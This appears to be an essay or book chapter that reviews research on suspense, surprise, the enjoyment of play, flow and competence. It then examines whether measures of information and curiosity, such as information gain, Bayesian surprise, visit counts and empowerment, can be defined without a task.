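*The critical moment is coming* (Li, Bramley and Gureckis, 2019) tested whether people feel suspense when the formula predicts it. The study recruited 263 people online to play a game based on Blackjack, with a deck of nine cards whose values the players knew. On each turn the computer showed two cards, and the player spun a wheel that chose one of them. Before spinning, players rated their suspense from 1 to 5. They earned 60 cents for each game they won. The experimenters had secretly fixed the sequence of cards the wheel would choose.

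Li and colleagues used the same cards with two different rules. Some players lost as soon as their total went above 7. Others lost only if their total was above 3 at the end, and since some cards had negative values, they could go over the limit and come back. The same draw could therefore be critical for one group and nearly irrelevant for the other. Across nine draws in three games, the difference between the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.80 with the difference the model predicted. This is good evidence that suspense depends on what people expect to learn and not just on what they see, although nine draws is a small number.

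The researchers also compared how well seven formulas fitted each player's ratings. Expected absolute change in belief was the best fit for 131 players, while the expected squared change, which the researchers attributed to Ely and colleagues, was the best fit for only 7. The researchers concluded that variance may not be the most natural measure of suspense. But the wheel gave each card an equal chance. With two equally likely results, the expected absolute change equals the standard deviation, which is Ely and colleagues' baseline measure. So the comparison supports Ely and colleagues' formula with the square root and counts only against the version without it.

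Simpler rules predicted other players' suspense better. Current uncertainty about winning was the best fit for 52 people, and closeness to the losing total was the best fit for 40. Players also reported more suspense in a game they were bound to lose than in one they were bound to win, though the formula gives zero for both. The later journal article, *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021), reports that most of these simple rules couldn't explain how suspense rose and fell across a wide range of games.

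### 2.8 million matches

The card players reported suspense but did not report enjoyment. *Beliefs That Entertain* (Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues, 2024) looked for a connection with enjoyment in League of Legends, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base in about half an hour. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the game. Using 133 variables, such as each player's gold and position, from 2.8 million matches in 2018, they estimated each team's chance of winning at every minute. These estimates served as a proxy for the players' beliefs. The outcome was whether a player started another match within an hour.

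About 59.6% of winners and 58.8% of losers kept playing, and the gap was 0.88 percentage points after adjusting for things like the time of day. Gandhi and colleagues compared the effects of suspense and surprise with this gap. One standard deviation more suspense than average raised continued play by 48% of the gap for losers and 21% for winners. One standard deviation more surprise lowered it by 18% of the gap for losers and 39% for winners. Matches with more suspense usually have more surprise too (the correlation is 0.87), so the two effects partly cancel in practice.

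Players' expectations of winning mattered more than either. Those who had expected to lose during the match were more likely to continue playing, whether they won or lost. A one standard deviation increase in a team's average chance of winning reduced continued play among losers by 1.5 times the gap, and among winners by about the whole gap. Gandhi and colleagues explain this by loss aversion, since a defeat hurts more when victory had seemed likely.

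They then searched for a better game using a program that made small changes to how quickly each stage of a match reveals the winner and scored each version with the estimated effects. The best version raised predicted continued play by 0.38 percentage points, which is 43% of the winner-loser gap, or less than one extra match for every 250 decisions. Predicted continued play rose by 1.70 points for losers and fell by 0.95 points for winners.

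The 43% gain is weak support for a theory of suspense. Average suspense per minute was the same in the optimised game as in the original, and average surprise was lower. Most of the gain came from letting losers find out sooner that they were losing. The figure is also a prediction from past matches, since nobody had played the optimised game. A more flexible statistical model predicted a gain of 103% of the gap, shared by winners and losers, but Gandhi and colleagues warn that such results were sensitive to which features they included.

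Studies of spectators are closer to the original theory, but their results differ on whether suspense or surprise matters more. In Gandhi and colleagues' summary, both raised the television audience for 80 Wimbledon matches, with surprise having two to five times the effect of suspense. In 540 British football matches, suspense had a much larger effect than surprise, and for professional Counter-Strike, another video game, surprise had hardly any effect. In *Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing*, Antony, Hartshorne and colleagues calculated surprise from changes in the probability of winning as basketball fans watched games. It predicted how much the fans' pupils widened and what they remembered, but wide pupils and good memory can also accompany disappointment.

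### Does playing again mean having fun?

Someone may start another match because they are enjoying the game, want to make up for a defeat, or are playing on a weekend. Weekends raised continued play by 2.12 points, more than twice as much as winning did. Gandhi and colleagues accept that the link between continued play and players' welfare is uncertain. Their best argument for the measure is that winning increases continued play and people presumably like winning, so continued play must partly reflect enjoyment. They recommend adding satisfaction surveys and purchase data.

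Asking people directly would be better still. *Surprise and when to schedule it* describes a platform for doing this with League of Legends spectators. Viewers update their stated beliefs as they watch, earn more for accurate reports, and rate the quality of the game afterwards. Asking viewers also removes the need to assume that their beliefs match a computer's estimates.

The players in Gandhi and colleagues' data also differ from the fan at the cup final in that they are trying to win, so their beliefs are forecasts of their own task performance. The fan is watching other people try to win, and neither formula includes a score for anything she does. But to apply either formula, someone must specify which outcome her beliefs are about, and she has to care about that outcome.

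### Stakes and content

A stranger's coin toss to decide whether to turn left or right has the same budget of 0.25 as an evenly matched World Cup final. Ely and colleagues don't claim that the two are equally exciting. Their model is meant for people who already have an interest in the outcome, and it lets a designer weight each outcome's contribution by its importance. Having too much at stake can also spoil the fun, as it can for someone awaiting the result of an operation. *Thrilling News Revisited* supports the idea that caring matters. Readers rated the suspense of news stories at 2.93 on average when the protagonist was likeable and 2.72 otherwise, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

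The weights make the theory more realistic, but the theory doesn't determine their values. They have to come from the spectator's loyalties and sympathies, which the theory takes as given.

The theory also leaves out prose, acting and athletic skill. Ely and colleagues reply that these accompany the information, and that suspense and surprise are only the component that novels, sports and casinos share. That is a reasonable defence of a partial theory, but it means a book can score highly without being good. *The suspense budget* makes this point with *The Da Vinci Code*, since the formula may explain the novel's popularity better than its literary merit.

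*Romeo and Juliet* announces the lovers' deaths in its prologue, which leaves no variance in the audience's beliefs about whether they survive. The essay's answer is that the audience moves on to another question, such as how the lovers will die. This may well be right, but a theorist who can choose the question after seeing which plays people like is open to the charge of triviality that Sun and Firestone brought against predictive processing. Ely and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by paying readers of a mystery to guess the murderer after each chapter, so that the experimenter fixes the question before anyone reports enjoying the book.

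Some writers doubt that suspense needs uncertainty. *Confronting a Paradox* cites Alfred Hitchcock, who said that the public must usually know all the facts, and Kendall Walton's example of a child who feels suspense every time he hears a story he has memorised. Hitchcock's remark is consistent with the model, because an audience that knows about every danger may still not know who will survive it. The child is harder to explain, because his next belief can't differ from his current one, so his suspense should be zero. A defender could say that he sets aside what he knows and imagines hearing the story for the first time, but then the formula would be using beliefs he only pretends to have.

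## Play and the fun of pursuing a goal

A football fan can enjoy a match without doing anything well herself. The players are trying to score, and they would probably enjoy the match much less if they didn't care whether they succeeded. If a player's fun depends on trying to perform well, a formula for that fun may need a term for performance.

### Unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In ordinary work, people look for efficient ways to get what they want, but game players accept rules that forbid the most efficient ways because those rules make the activity possible. A marathon runner, for example, wants to reach the finish line on foot, even though a taxi would be faster.

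The Marginalian (2026) quotes a passage in which Suits separates the goals a player can have. Getting the ball through the hoop is the "prelusory" goal, which one can describe without mentioning basketball. Winning is the "lusory" goal, which makes sense only within the game. What the player hopes to get from playing, such as exercise or company, isn't strictly part of the game.

Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, uses this account to distinguish two reasons for playing. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for something it brings, such as prize money. A striving player takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. This distinction is separate from the one between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, because someone who runs marathons for her health is a striving player with an extrinsic motive. A person can play for both reasons.

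Nguyen's evidence for striving play includes his own racquetball games with his wife. Suppose they are evenly matched, and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept. Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would spoil the games by making them one-sided. He still has to try wholeheartedly to win each match.

He also describes "stupid games", which are fun only if the players try to win but are most fun when they fail. In one party game, guests put paper bags over their own heads and stumble about trying to remove everyone else's. The winner is the last person wearing a bag, and the best part is watching how long the winner takes to notice. Performance would be a poor measure of fun here, even though the game would be no fun if nobody tried to win.

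Nguyen calls the goals of such games disposable ends. Players may care intensely about green cardboard tokens during a game, despite having no interest in them before or after it. But while the game lasts, a striving player has to forget that the goal is disposable. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who so enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly that he kept giving him money whenever the game was about to end. Anyone who openly tried to maximise the time spent struggling would have reason to prolong any game without a time limit in the same way, and would lose the absorption that made the struggle worthwhile.

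An agent built on this model would therefore need two levels. The outer level would choose a goal for the sake of the activity, and the inner level would pursue that goal as if it mattered in itself. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, sees a problem with the outer level. She agrees that human motives are fluid, but objects that Nguyen's account relies on an enduring self with its own goals while also calling that self into question. Without such a self, she argues, games look more like the rest of life, and both look riskier. One risk is that a player might be unable to let go of the game's goal.

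Another philosopher, Thomas Hurka, gives performance more weight. He argues that games are valuable mainly for the achievement they make possible, so winning a harder game is better. Nguyen replies in *Defending Games* that achievement can't explain the variety of ways people play, and that aesthetic value matters at least as much. For example, a climber may enjoy the feeling that her abilities exactly fit the rock. An easy game can also be worth playing for the feeling of power it gives, which is hard to explain if the value of games comes mainly from their difficulty.

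### The long way to the stickers

If Suits is right, people at play should go to trouble they would otherwise avoid. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) tested this with 38 children aged four and five. In one room, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. In another, a cup of pencils stood on a low desk, while more pencils hung on the wall, some so high that the children had to jump to reach them. Each child visited both rooms. In one, the experimenter asked for help fetching the object, and in the other she suggested playing a game to get it.

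| Children who took a costly route | Asked to help | Told to play |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Pencils | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Both rooms | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

The difference in the pencil room alone could be chance, but the overall difference is large. The children at play weren't just being careless. All 13 who took a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who didn't go straight to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round it five times, and another walked it backwards.

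Chu and Schulz call this behaviour "conditionally rational" because whether an action is efficient depends on the goal and its constraints. Walking straight across the carpet is the efficient way to get stickers, but following the tape is efficient if the goal is to get them *by the spiral*. Judged by time alone, the children at play would seem to have performed badly, though nearly all of them performed well by their own rules.

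The experimenter suggested a game, which may have prompted some children to invent rules. Chu and Schulz doubt that the wording mattered much and point out that children often invent rules unprompted, for example when they try to cross a room without touching the floor.

In another experiment, Chu and Schulz asked four- and five-year-olds to find a ball hidden either in a single drawer or in a set of twelve. If the ball is equally likely to be in either place, opening the single drawer provides 1 bit of information, and opening one of the twelve provides 0.25 bits. When the children needed the ball for a toy ramp, 34 of 40 started with the single drawer. When the experimenter invited them to play hide-and-seek, 29 of 40 chose the set of twelve.

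This choice could reflect either a preference for inefficient search or a desire for information. In the hide-and-seek version, the experimenter asked which drawers the child wanted to play with, and the child may have assumed that the ball would be in whichever set she picked. If so, she would have learned nothing by searching the single drawer, but would have gained 3.6 bits of information by finding the ball among the twelve.

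The stickers are harder for an information-seeking theory to explain, because they were in plain view whichever way the children walked. Chu and Schulz conclude that rewards for learning don't fully account for human play. They suggest that people also enjoy thinking through problems they have made up, which may lead to ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had.

### Expecting to be pleasantly surprised

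None of this determines which goal a player will make up. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes using a single quantity both to choose a goal and to pursue it. He distinguishes exogenous objectives from endogenous ones, which he calls subjective functions. An exogenous objective, such as the score in a video game, doesn't depend on any feature of the agent, so a designer can apply it to every agent in the same way. An endogenous objective depends on the agent's own features, so two agents that behave identically can get different scores.

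His example is expected prediction error. Unlike surprisal, it concerns mistakes in predicting reward, so a pleasant surprise counts as positive and a disappointment as negative. Suppose an agent chooses a goal and gets a reward R of 1 for reaching it. The value V of a position is the reward the agent will earn from there on average, with each step of delay multiplying it by a discount factor γ. The agent doesn't know V, but it has an estimate, V̂. At each step t, its prediction error is

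δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

where sₜ is its position. Expected prediction error is the discounted total:

U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Most of this sum cancels. The first error contains +γV̂(s₁), and the second, once discounted, contains −γV̂(s₁). The same happens to every later estimate. What remains is the discounted reward, whose average is V(s₀), minus the estimate the agent started with:

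U = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

This holds as long as the agent doesn't revise its estimates while adding up the errors.

Suppose the exit of a maze is three steps away and γ is 0.9. The true value of the starting position is 0.9³, or 0.729. A newcomer who doubts she will get out estimates it at 0.3.

| Position | Her estimate | Prediction error | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.060 |
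| After one step | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.05 | 0.045 |
| After two steps | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.324 |
| Exit | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.729 minus 0.3, or 0.429. A five-step detour would bring only 0.290, so she does best by taking the shortest route, just as the children did best by keeping to the spiral once they had chosen it. Once she knows the maze, her estimate rises to 0.729 and the reward for running it again is zero, whereas an agent that maximised value would run the same maze forever.

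Gershman's agent instead looks for a new goal with the largest expected error. Very easy goals offer little because the agent already values them correctly, and impossible ones offer nothing because their true value is zero. In a variant, the agent also gives some weight to value. With a weight of 0.2, the familiar maze is still worth 0.146, which is consistent with people replaying games they have mastered.

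Gershman cites a gambling experiment in which people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. People also tend to prefer pay that rises over time, even when the total is lower. Both findings fit the theory, but they concern how people feel about money, not how they choose games.

The difficulty is that a well-calibrated agent can't expect to be pleasantly surprised, just as the football fan can't expect her belief to rise. The newcomer could avoid this by comparing how well she does now with how well she could do after practice, but that would make the measure similar to learning progress. Gershman notes that an agent may not know the best way to reach a goal when choosing it, and would have to rely on a stand-in. He describes the proposal as "not, however, fully worked out as a practical algorithm".

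The formula also favours pessimists, since outcomes are more likely to exceed a lower estimate. Gershman writes that optimism makes the expected error positive, but his own equation implies the opposite. He uses optimism to explain why some people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid genetic tests, and pessimism to explain why pigeons chose an even chance of food, with a coloured light announcing the result, over certain food. Both explanations are possible, but without an independent measure of the estimates, the theory can explain either seeking or avoiding information.

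### Immersion in means and ends

Psychologists call immersion in an activity "flow". Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, propose that flow increases with the mutual information between means (M) and ends (E), which is how much seeing M is expected to reduce uncertainty about E. M is a state, such as hitting a bullseye, that a person brings about to reach a goal, and E is the outcome, such as winning a prize.

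In one experimental game, a tile appears on a screen and the player tries to press a key before it vanishes. Suppose she hits half the tiles, and wins a jackpot after 90% of hits and 10% of misses. Before each tile, her uncertainty about the jackpot is 1 bit. Once she knows whether she hit it, her uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between hitting and winning is 0.53 bits. If she wins after every hit and never after a miss, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the chances are 60% and 40%, it is only 0.03 bits.

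Mutual information doesn't measure success. If every hit wins a 10-cent jackpot and every miss wins nothing, a player who hits 80% of the tiles earns an average of 8 cents a round and one who hits 20% earns 2 cents, but the mutual information is 0.72 bits for both.

The researchers secretly controlled how often people succeeded. Some tiles vanished after a quarter of a second, too fast for almost anyone to respond, while others stayed for three-quarters of a second, which was ample time. Players felt they were slightly too slow on some rounds and just in time on others. In the first two experiments, with 365 and 249 participants, players rated games with more mutual information as more immersive, regardless of how much the games paid.

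In one version of the game in the third experiment, a miss was equally likely to cost nothing or 2 cents, and the tile's colour showed which. The extra outcome raised the mutual information from 1 bit to 1.5. Players rated this version about 0.3 points more immersive, on a nine-point scale, than the versions in which misses were always free or always cost 2 cents. They also enjoyed it more than the version with constant penalties, but not measurably more than the version with none.

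In the fourth experiment, some of the 941 participants played the game and the rest only watched the tiles and jackpots. More mutual information made the game more immersive for the players but not for the spectators. This suggests that causing the result adds something that watching it doesn't, although spectators can still feel suspense.

The players didn't need to be skilled, however. The timing of the tiles largely fixed their success in advance, so they differed from the spectators in that they were trying. Skill made no difference in the last experiment, in which 397 people played 50 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors and 50 of Odds vs. Evens against a computer that chose at random. Rock, Paper, Scissors has 1.58 bits of mutual information and Odds vs. Evens has 1. Rock, Paper, Scissors scored 0.59 points higher for both immersion and enjoyment, even though it paid a third less on average.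 But the two games differ in other ways, including the number of moves to choose from, so the tile experiments are better evidence for the formula.

The evidence is also better for immersion than for fun. In the second experiment, people were more likely to choose to replay the game with more mutual information, but their enjoyment ratings didn't clearly rise with it. And it isn't always obvious what to count as M and E. One darts player may think only of hitting or missing the bullseye, while another may care how close she gets. Melnikoff and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the theory hard to apply outside games with clear means and ends.

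On this account, flow needn't fade with learning. Someone betting on tosses of a coin she knows is fair gets 1 bit of mutual information per toss, however long she plays. Her expected prediction error is zero, because she already values the bet correctly. Melnikoff and colleagues offer slot machines as an example of high mutual information, and their measure explains more easily than Gershman's why some people find it hard to stop playing them. The researchers speculate that flow helps people notice which actions are worth learning about, but if so, it can continue long after there is nothing left to learn.

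### Four kinds of competence

Self-determination theory, an influential psychological theory of motivation, treats competence as a basic human need. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) match each of four distinct meanings of competence to rewards from reinforcement learning. The table applies the four meanings to a girl throwing balls at a basket.

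| Facet | What she might enjoy | Example of a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Her throw knocks over a lamp | Size of the change she causes, divided by the square root of the number of times she has seen the result |
| Skill use | She is throwing overarm | Logarithm of the probability of identifying the skill from its result |
| Task performance | The ball lands in the basket | Minus the distance from the goal |
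| Capacity growth | She scores 5 times in 10, up from 2 | Rate of change of her success |

The reward for effectance doesn't require a goal, so she earns it even if she hits the lamp by accident. If the lamp's fall changes the scene by 4 units, she earns 4 the first time, 2 the fourth time and 1 the sixteenth. She does need to distinguish the changes she causes from those that would have happened anyway.

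The example for skill use doesn't require success either. If a program has four skills and the result gives no information about which one it is using, the probability of identifying the skill is 1/4 and the reward is −2 bits. If the result identifies the skill with certainty, the reward is 0, the maximum. A program trained this way learned to run, hop and flip, although the reward didn't specify any of these movements and would have been just as high for four clearly different ways of falling over.

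Task performance and capacity growth both need a standard of success, but the person who performs best may not be the one growing fastest. An expert who scores nine times in ten every week performs well but isn't growing, while the girl performs worse but is growing quickly. Capacity growth is learning progress applied to a skill, so an agent that sought it would leave the basket once its scores levelled off, while an agent rewarded for task performance would stay.

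Lintunen and colleagues find that measures of learning progress can also represent choosing which skill to use and performing at a demanding level, so the facets partly overlap. But they see no clear formal connection among effectance, doing well at an intended task and adding new skills. When Schmidhuber grinned at his juggling, he may have been enjoying the effect of his hands on the balls, using a skill, keeping the balls in the air, or improving. Lintunen and colleagues haven't tested which of these formulas predicts people's enjoyment.

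A player's fun doesn't always require trying to perform well, since players can enjoy effectance even when they cause something by accident. Nguyen also accepts that some make-believe games have no obstacles. He contrasts rock climbing with dancing alone in headphones. Both can feel graceful, but a climber also enjoys her movement as the solution to a problem, which she can do only if she is trying to get up the rock.

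## Whether these quantities can be defined without a task

Unlike a climber's pleasure in solving a rock face, information gain and compression progress don't seem to depend on a goal. Their formulas contain only probabilities and code lengths, so they appear to be separable in definition. A sceptic could reply that the task is there but hidden:

1. A measure of interest is a measure of change in an agent's model of the world.
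2. Measuring such a change requires a loss function, which scores how good each version of the model is.
3. A loss function is the payoff of some task.
4. So every measure of interest is a measure of performance on a hidden task.

If these quantities cannot be defined without a task, nobody can build a curious agent without giving it one. The idea that a loss is the payoff of some task is the best place to start because it has the most mathematical support.

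### Two scanners

Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and an agent can use one of two scanners to look at it. The intermittent scanner shows the correct answer half the time and a blank screen otherwise. The error-prone scanner always shows an answer, which is right 80% of the time.

Before the scan, the agent's uncertainty is 1 bit. The intermittent scanner removes all of it half the time, for an expected information gain of 0.5 bits. The error-prone scanner always leaves 0.722 bits, for a gain of 0.278 bits. But if the agent earns a point for guessing the coin correctly, the error-prone scanner is better, because it lets the agent guess correctly 80% of the time. With the intermittent scanner, the agent knows the answer half the time and has to guess blindly the other half, so it is right only 75% of the time.

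Now suppose a wrong guess loses 9 points and the agent may pass without penalty. With the intermittent scanner, the agent guesses when it sees an answer and otherwise passes. With the error-prone scanner, the agent would lose a point on average by guessing, so it always passes.

| | Intermittent scanner | Error-prone scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.5 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Average score at one point per right guess | 0.75 | 0.80 |
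| Average score if wrong guesses cost 9 and passing is free | 0.5 | 0 |

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as good as another for every possible task exactly when someone with the first could use it to simulate the second (Azrieli and Lehrer, *The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure*, 2004). The owner of the intermittent scanner could simulate a scanner that is right 75% of the time by tossing a coin whenever the screen is blank, but she could not simulate one that is right 80% of the time. The owner of the error-prone scanner can't simulate the intermittent one either, because nothing she does with its answers can make her certain. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* demonstrates how a computer can search for a way to simulate one signal with another in larger problems.

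Blackwell's ordering is therefore only partial. It ranks some pairs of signals but not the two scanners, because which scanner is better depends on the task. A measure that gives every signal a number has to rank the scanners anyway, and any ranking will be wrong for some tasks.

Even for a single task, the order can depend on the agent's starting beliefs. Feldman showed in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments* that a fixed measure of uncertainty still gives only a partial order if the ranking must hold for all starting beliefs. For example, if the agent is already 90% sure that the coin shows heads, the error-prone scanner can't change the agent's guess, so it doesn't help. The intermittent scanner raises the agent's accuracy from 90% to 95%, so it is now better for simple guessing.

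The value of information also depends on what the agent can do with it. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks a patient's hand is equally likely to be sprained or broken, and who can put it in a cast or do nothing. Any evidence helps her choose. But if she can also prescribe gentle exercises, weak evidence becomes worthless, because she would prescribe the exercises whatever it showed.

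### Knowledge for its own sake

Scientists often run experiments without a decision in mind. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's measure to design experiments whose purpose was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". This literature now calls Lindley's measure information gain. On this view, the intermittent scanner is more informative even though it would lose a guessing game.

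Morris DeGroot, another statistician, expected the choice of measure to depend on how an experimenter would use what she learned. *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) gives each belief a number for its uncertainty and defines the information in an experiment as how much it should reduce that number on average. Entropy is one possible number, but an experimenter who knows her possible actions and their losses can derive the number from them. In the guessing game, a natural choice is the chance of a wrong guess, which falls from 50% to 25% with the intermittent scanner and to 20% with the error-prone one.

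DeGroot's later paper, *Changes in Utility as Information*, argued against a sharp distinction, drawn by some writers, between measures of information that depend on an agent's payoffs and measures that depend only on its probabilities. Choosing an uncertainty function amounts to choosing the payoffs of some decision problem. DeGroot also proved that every measure constructed from payoffs in this way is additive, meaning that the expected information from two observations equals what the agent expects from the first plus what it then expects from the second. Lindley and others had taken this property to single out Shannon's measure, so the proof removed one reason for thinking that measure is special.

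DeGroot acknowledged another reason to consider bits neutral, which is that they don't depend on how the agent describes the unknown quantity. Suppose the sides of a cube are equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 centimetres long. One clue reveals whether the length is 1, and another whether it is 3. Each provides 0.918 bits, and they are equally useful to someone who estimates the length and is penalised by the square of her error. But if she estimates the volume instead, which is 1, 8 or 27 cubic centimetres, the second clue is nearly twice as useful as the first. So bits are a reasonable default for an agent that doesn't know which description of the world will matter.

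Bernardo (1979) answered Lindley's position in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* by showing that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a suitable set of decisions and a reasonable constraint on the payoffs. The scientist's decision in this case is which probabilities to report, so whether inquiry counts as a task depends on whether reporting one's beliefs does.

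### Valid measures of information

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, worked out exactly which measures correspond to decisions. In their framework, a decision problem is a set of actions with a payoff for each action in each possible state of the world. Suppose some news moves an agent's belief from q to p. The value of the news is

v(p, q) = expected payoff of the best action for p − expected payoff of the best action for q

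The agent uses the new belief, p, to calculate both averages, so the value is how much it thinks it would have lost by acting on its old belief.

Changes in belief of similar size can have very different values. If the agent earns a point for guessing the coin correctly, moving from 49% to 90% confidence in heads is worth 0.8 points. The agent switches its guess from tails, which now has a 10% chance of being right, to heads, which has a 90% chance. Moving from 51% to 90% is worth nothing, because the agent would have guessed heads anyway.

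Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in at least one decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it meets three conditions:

- News that leaves the agent's belief unchanged contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
- For any two signals, the expected total information is the same whichever the agent observes first.

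Because amounts can't be negative, the actual fall in entropy can't serve as the measure of a single piece of news. If an agent is 90% sure of something and the news reduces its confidence to 50%, its entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so the measure would be −0.53 bits. Yet the news was useful, since it exposed misplaced confidence. The Bayesian surprise of the same news is positive, at 0.74 bits.

Bayesian surprise, as Itti and Baldi define it, meets all three conditions. To find a decision problem behind it, imagine a forecaster who reports a probability for each state and receives the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. This payoff is called a log score, and it is log loss with the sign reversed. Her best report is what she actually believes, so the value of news to her is

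Σ p log₂ p − Σ p log₂ q = Σ p log₂ (p/q) = D(p‖q)

Bayesian surprise is the gain in a forecaster's expected log score when she updates her report after an observation. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the first toss is a tail, the forecaster becomes certain that the coin is fair, and her expected score rises from −1 to 0, a gain of 1 bit. If it is a head, her old report would score −1 on average and her new one −0.918, a gain of 0.082 bits. Her expected gain before the toss is 0.311 bits, which is the information gain of the toss. Information gain in bits is therefore the expected value of an observation to someone who earns a log score.

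The version of Bayesian surprise that Modirshanechi and colleagues use, with the prior and posterior swapped, isn't valid. Unlike the unswapped version, it doesn't correspond to any decision problem, because it fails Frankel and Kamenica's condition about order. Given their other conditions, that condition is equivalent to requiring that information have the same expected total whether it arrives in one step or two. Suppose evidence will move a belief from 50% to either 90% or 10%. The swapped divergence is 0.74 bits if this happens in one step, but its expected total is only 0.66 bits if the belief first moves to 70% or 30%.

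Frankel and Kamenica also show what sort of task lies behind a valid measure. For a yes-or-no question, every decision problem is equivalent to a collection of simple bets. Each bet has a cutoff r. It gains 1 − r if the answer is yes and loses r if it is no, so an agent should accept it only if its probability of yes is above r. The error-prone scanner is more useful for bets with cutoffs between 40% and 60%, and the intermittent scanner for other cutoffs. The guessing game consists entirely of bets with a cutoff of 50%. Entropy gives each bet a weight proportional to

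1 / [r(1 − r)]

This gives about 25 times as much weight to a cutoff of 1% as to one of 50%. An agent that counts bits therefore values near-certainty very highly, so it prefers the scanner that sometimes provides certainty.

The log score is minus infinity for someone who gave the true answer a probability of zero, and no ordinary task has payoffs like that. Frankel and Kamenica note that no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty.

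### Distance between beliefs

The most popular measure of information is the reward in a forecasting task, which supports the sceptic's argument. But the argument also wrongly assumes that measuring a change in a model requires a loss function. We can instead measure how far a belief has moved.

Suppose a football fan has recorded a match between two equally strong teams. She can read a half-time report, which will leave her 75% confident that one team won, and she can look up the result. If she looks up the result first, her belief moves by 0.5 and the report adds nothing. If she reads the report first, her belief moves in two steps, and the expected total rises to 0.625. Because the total depends on the order, the distance her belief moves isn't the value of news in any decision problem.

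Frankel and Kamenica prove that no metric on beliefs is the value of news to anyone. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical beliefs, and is never longer than a route through a third belief. So the measure of surprise they had proposed with Jeffrey Ely in *Suspense and Surprise* is not the value of news to anyone. Neither is their measure of suspense, since its total is also higher when the report comes first. It would be without its square root, because squared distance is the value of news to a forecaster whose loss is the square of her error.

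This failure helps to explain why distance might suit entertainment. Frankel and Kamenica consider schemes for paying a seller of information that never charge the seller and pay nothing when beliefs stay the same. They prove that, among these schemes, only valid measures never give the seller a reason to delay. A seller paid by how far beliefs move would earn more by publishing the report first and the result later. That delay benefits a reader of thrillers, though not someone who has to act on the news.

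If the sceptic says that the fan's task is to be surprised, and that she performs it well when her belief changes a lot, then by the same reasoning any number an agent maximises is the payoff of the task of maximising that number. The argument would be correct for every possible objective, so we could learn nothing about interest from it.

### Visit counts, empowerment and logical depth

The sceptic also assumes that interest is a change in a model. This is true of information gain, learning progress and compression progress, but not of surprisal. Each toss of a coin known to be fair has 1 bit of surprisal, yet it doesn't change the agent's model. Surprisal is still a log loss, and therefore a prediction score. Some other intrinsic rewards don't involve a changing model or, in their simplest forms, a loss.

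The simplest of these quantities is a visit count, which might reward an agent with 1/√n the nth time it meets a situation. The formula contains no probabilities or payoffs, but someone has to decide which situations count as the same. In the three-channel example, an agent that groups moments by the last four symbols finds 2 situations on the clock, 15 on the hidden rule and 16 on the static, so the static and the hidden rule are almost equally novel. If it groups moments by the last hundred symbols, the clock and the hidden rule still have 2 and 15 situations, but almost every moment of static is new, so the agent watches the static. If it looks only at the current symbol, each channel has two situations and all three are equally novel.

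A grouping determines which differences matter, much as a loss function does, but it doesn't rank outcomes. A designer could still use it to introduce a task. In a game where the score only goes up, grouping situations by score would reward the agent for reaching higher scores. Grouping them by location would not, unless the designer chose the locations with the score in mind. So a visit count can be free of any task, but checking this requires knowing how the grouping was chosen.

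A reward for having influence over the world has no need of a changing model either. In 2005, the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, which is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later states. Channel capacity is the most information that can pass through a channel, so

empowerment = max I(action; later state)

where the maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. Suppose an agent on a grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. On an open floor it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, for 1.58 bits, and if it is shut in a box of one square, its empowerment is zero. Noise reduces empowerment. A switch that puts a lamp in the chosen state 80% of the time gives 0.278 bits, the same as the information from the error-prone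 scanner. A noisy television without a remote control gives none, because the images don't depend on what the agent does.

An agent that knows its grid perfectly still has 2.32 bits of empowerment, so empowerment doesn't measure a change in the agent's model. It doesn't depend on a goal, but it does depend on what the agent can sense and how far ahead it looks. Over two moves on the open floor, the agent can reach 13 squares, which gives it 3.70 bits of empowerment. An agent in a narrow corridor that leads to a large hall may have little empowerment over one move but a lot over twenty.

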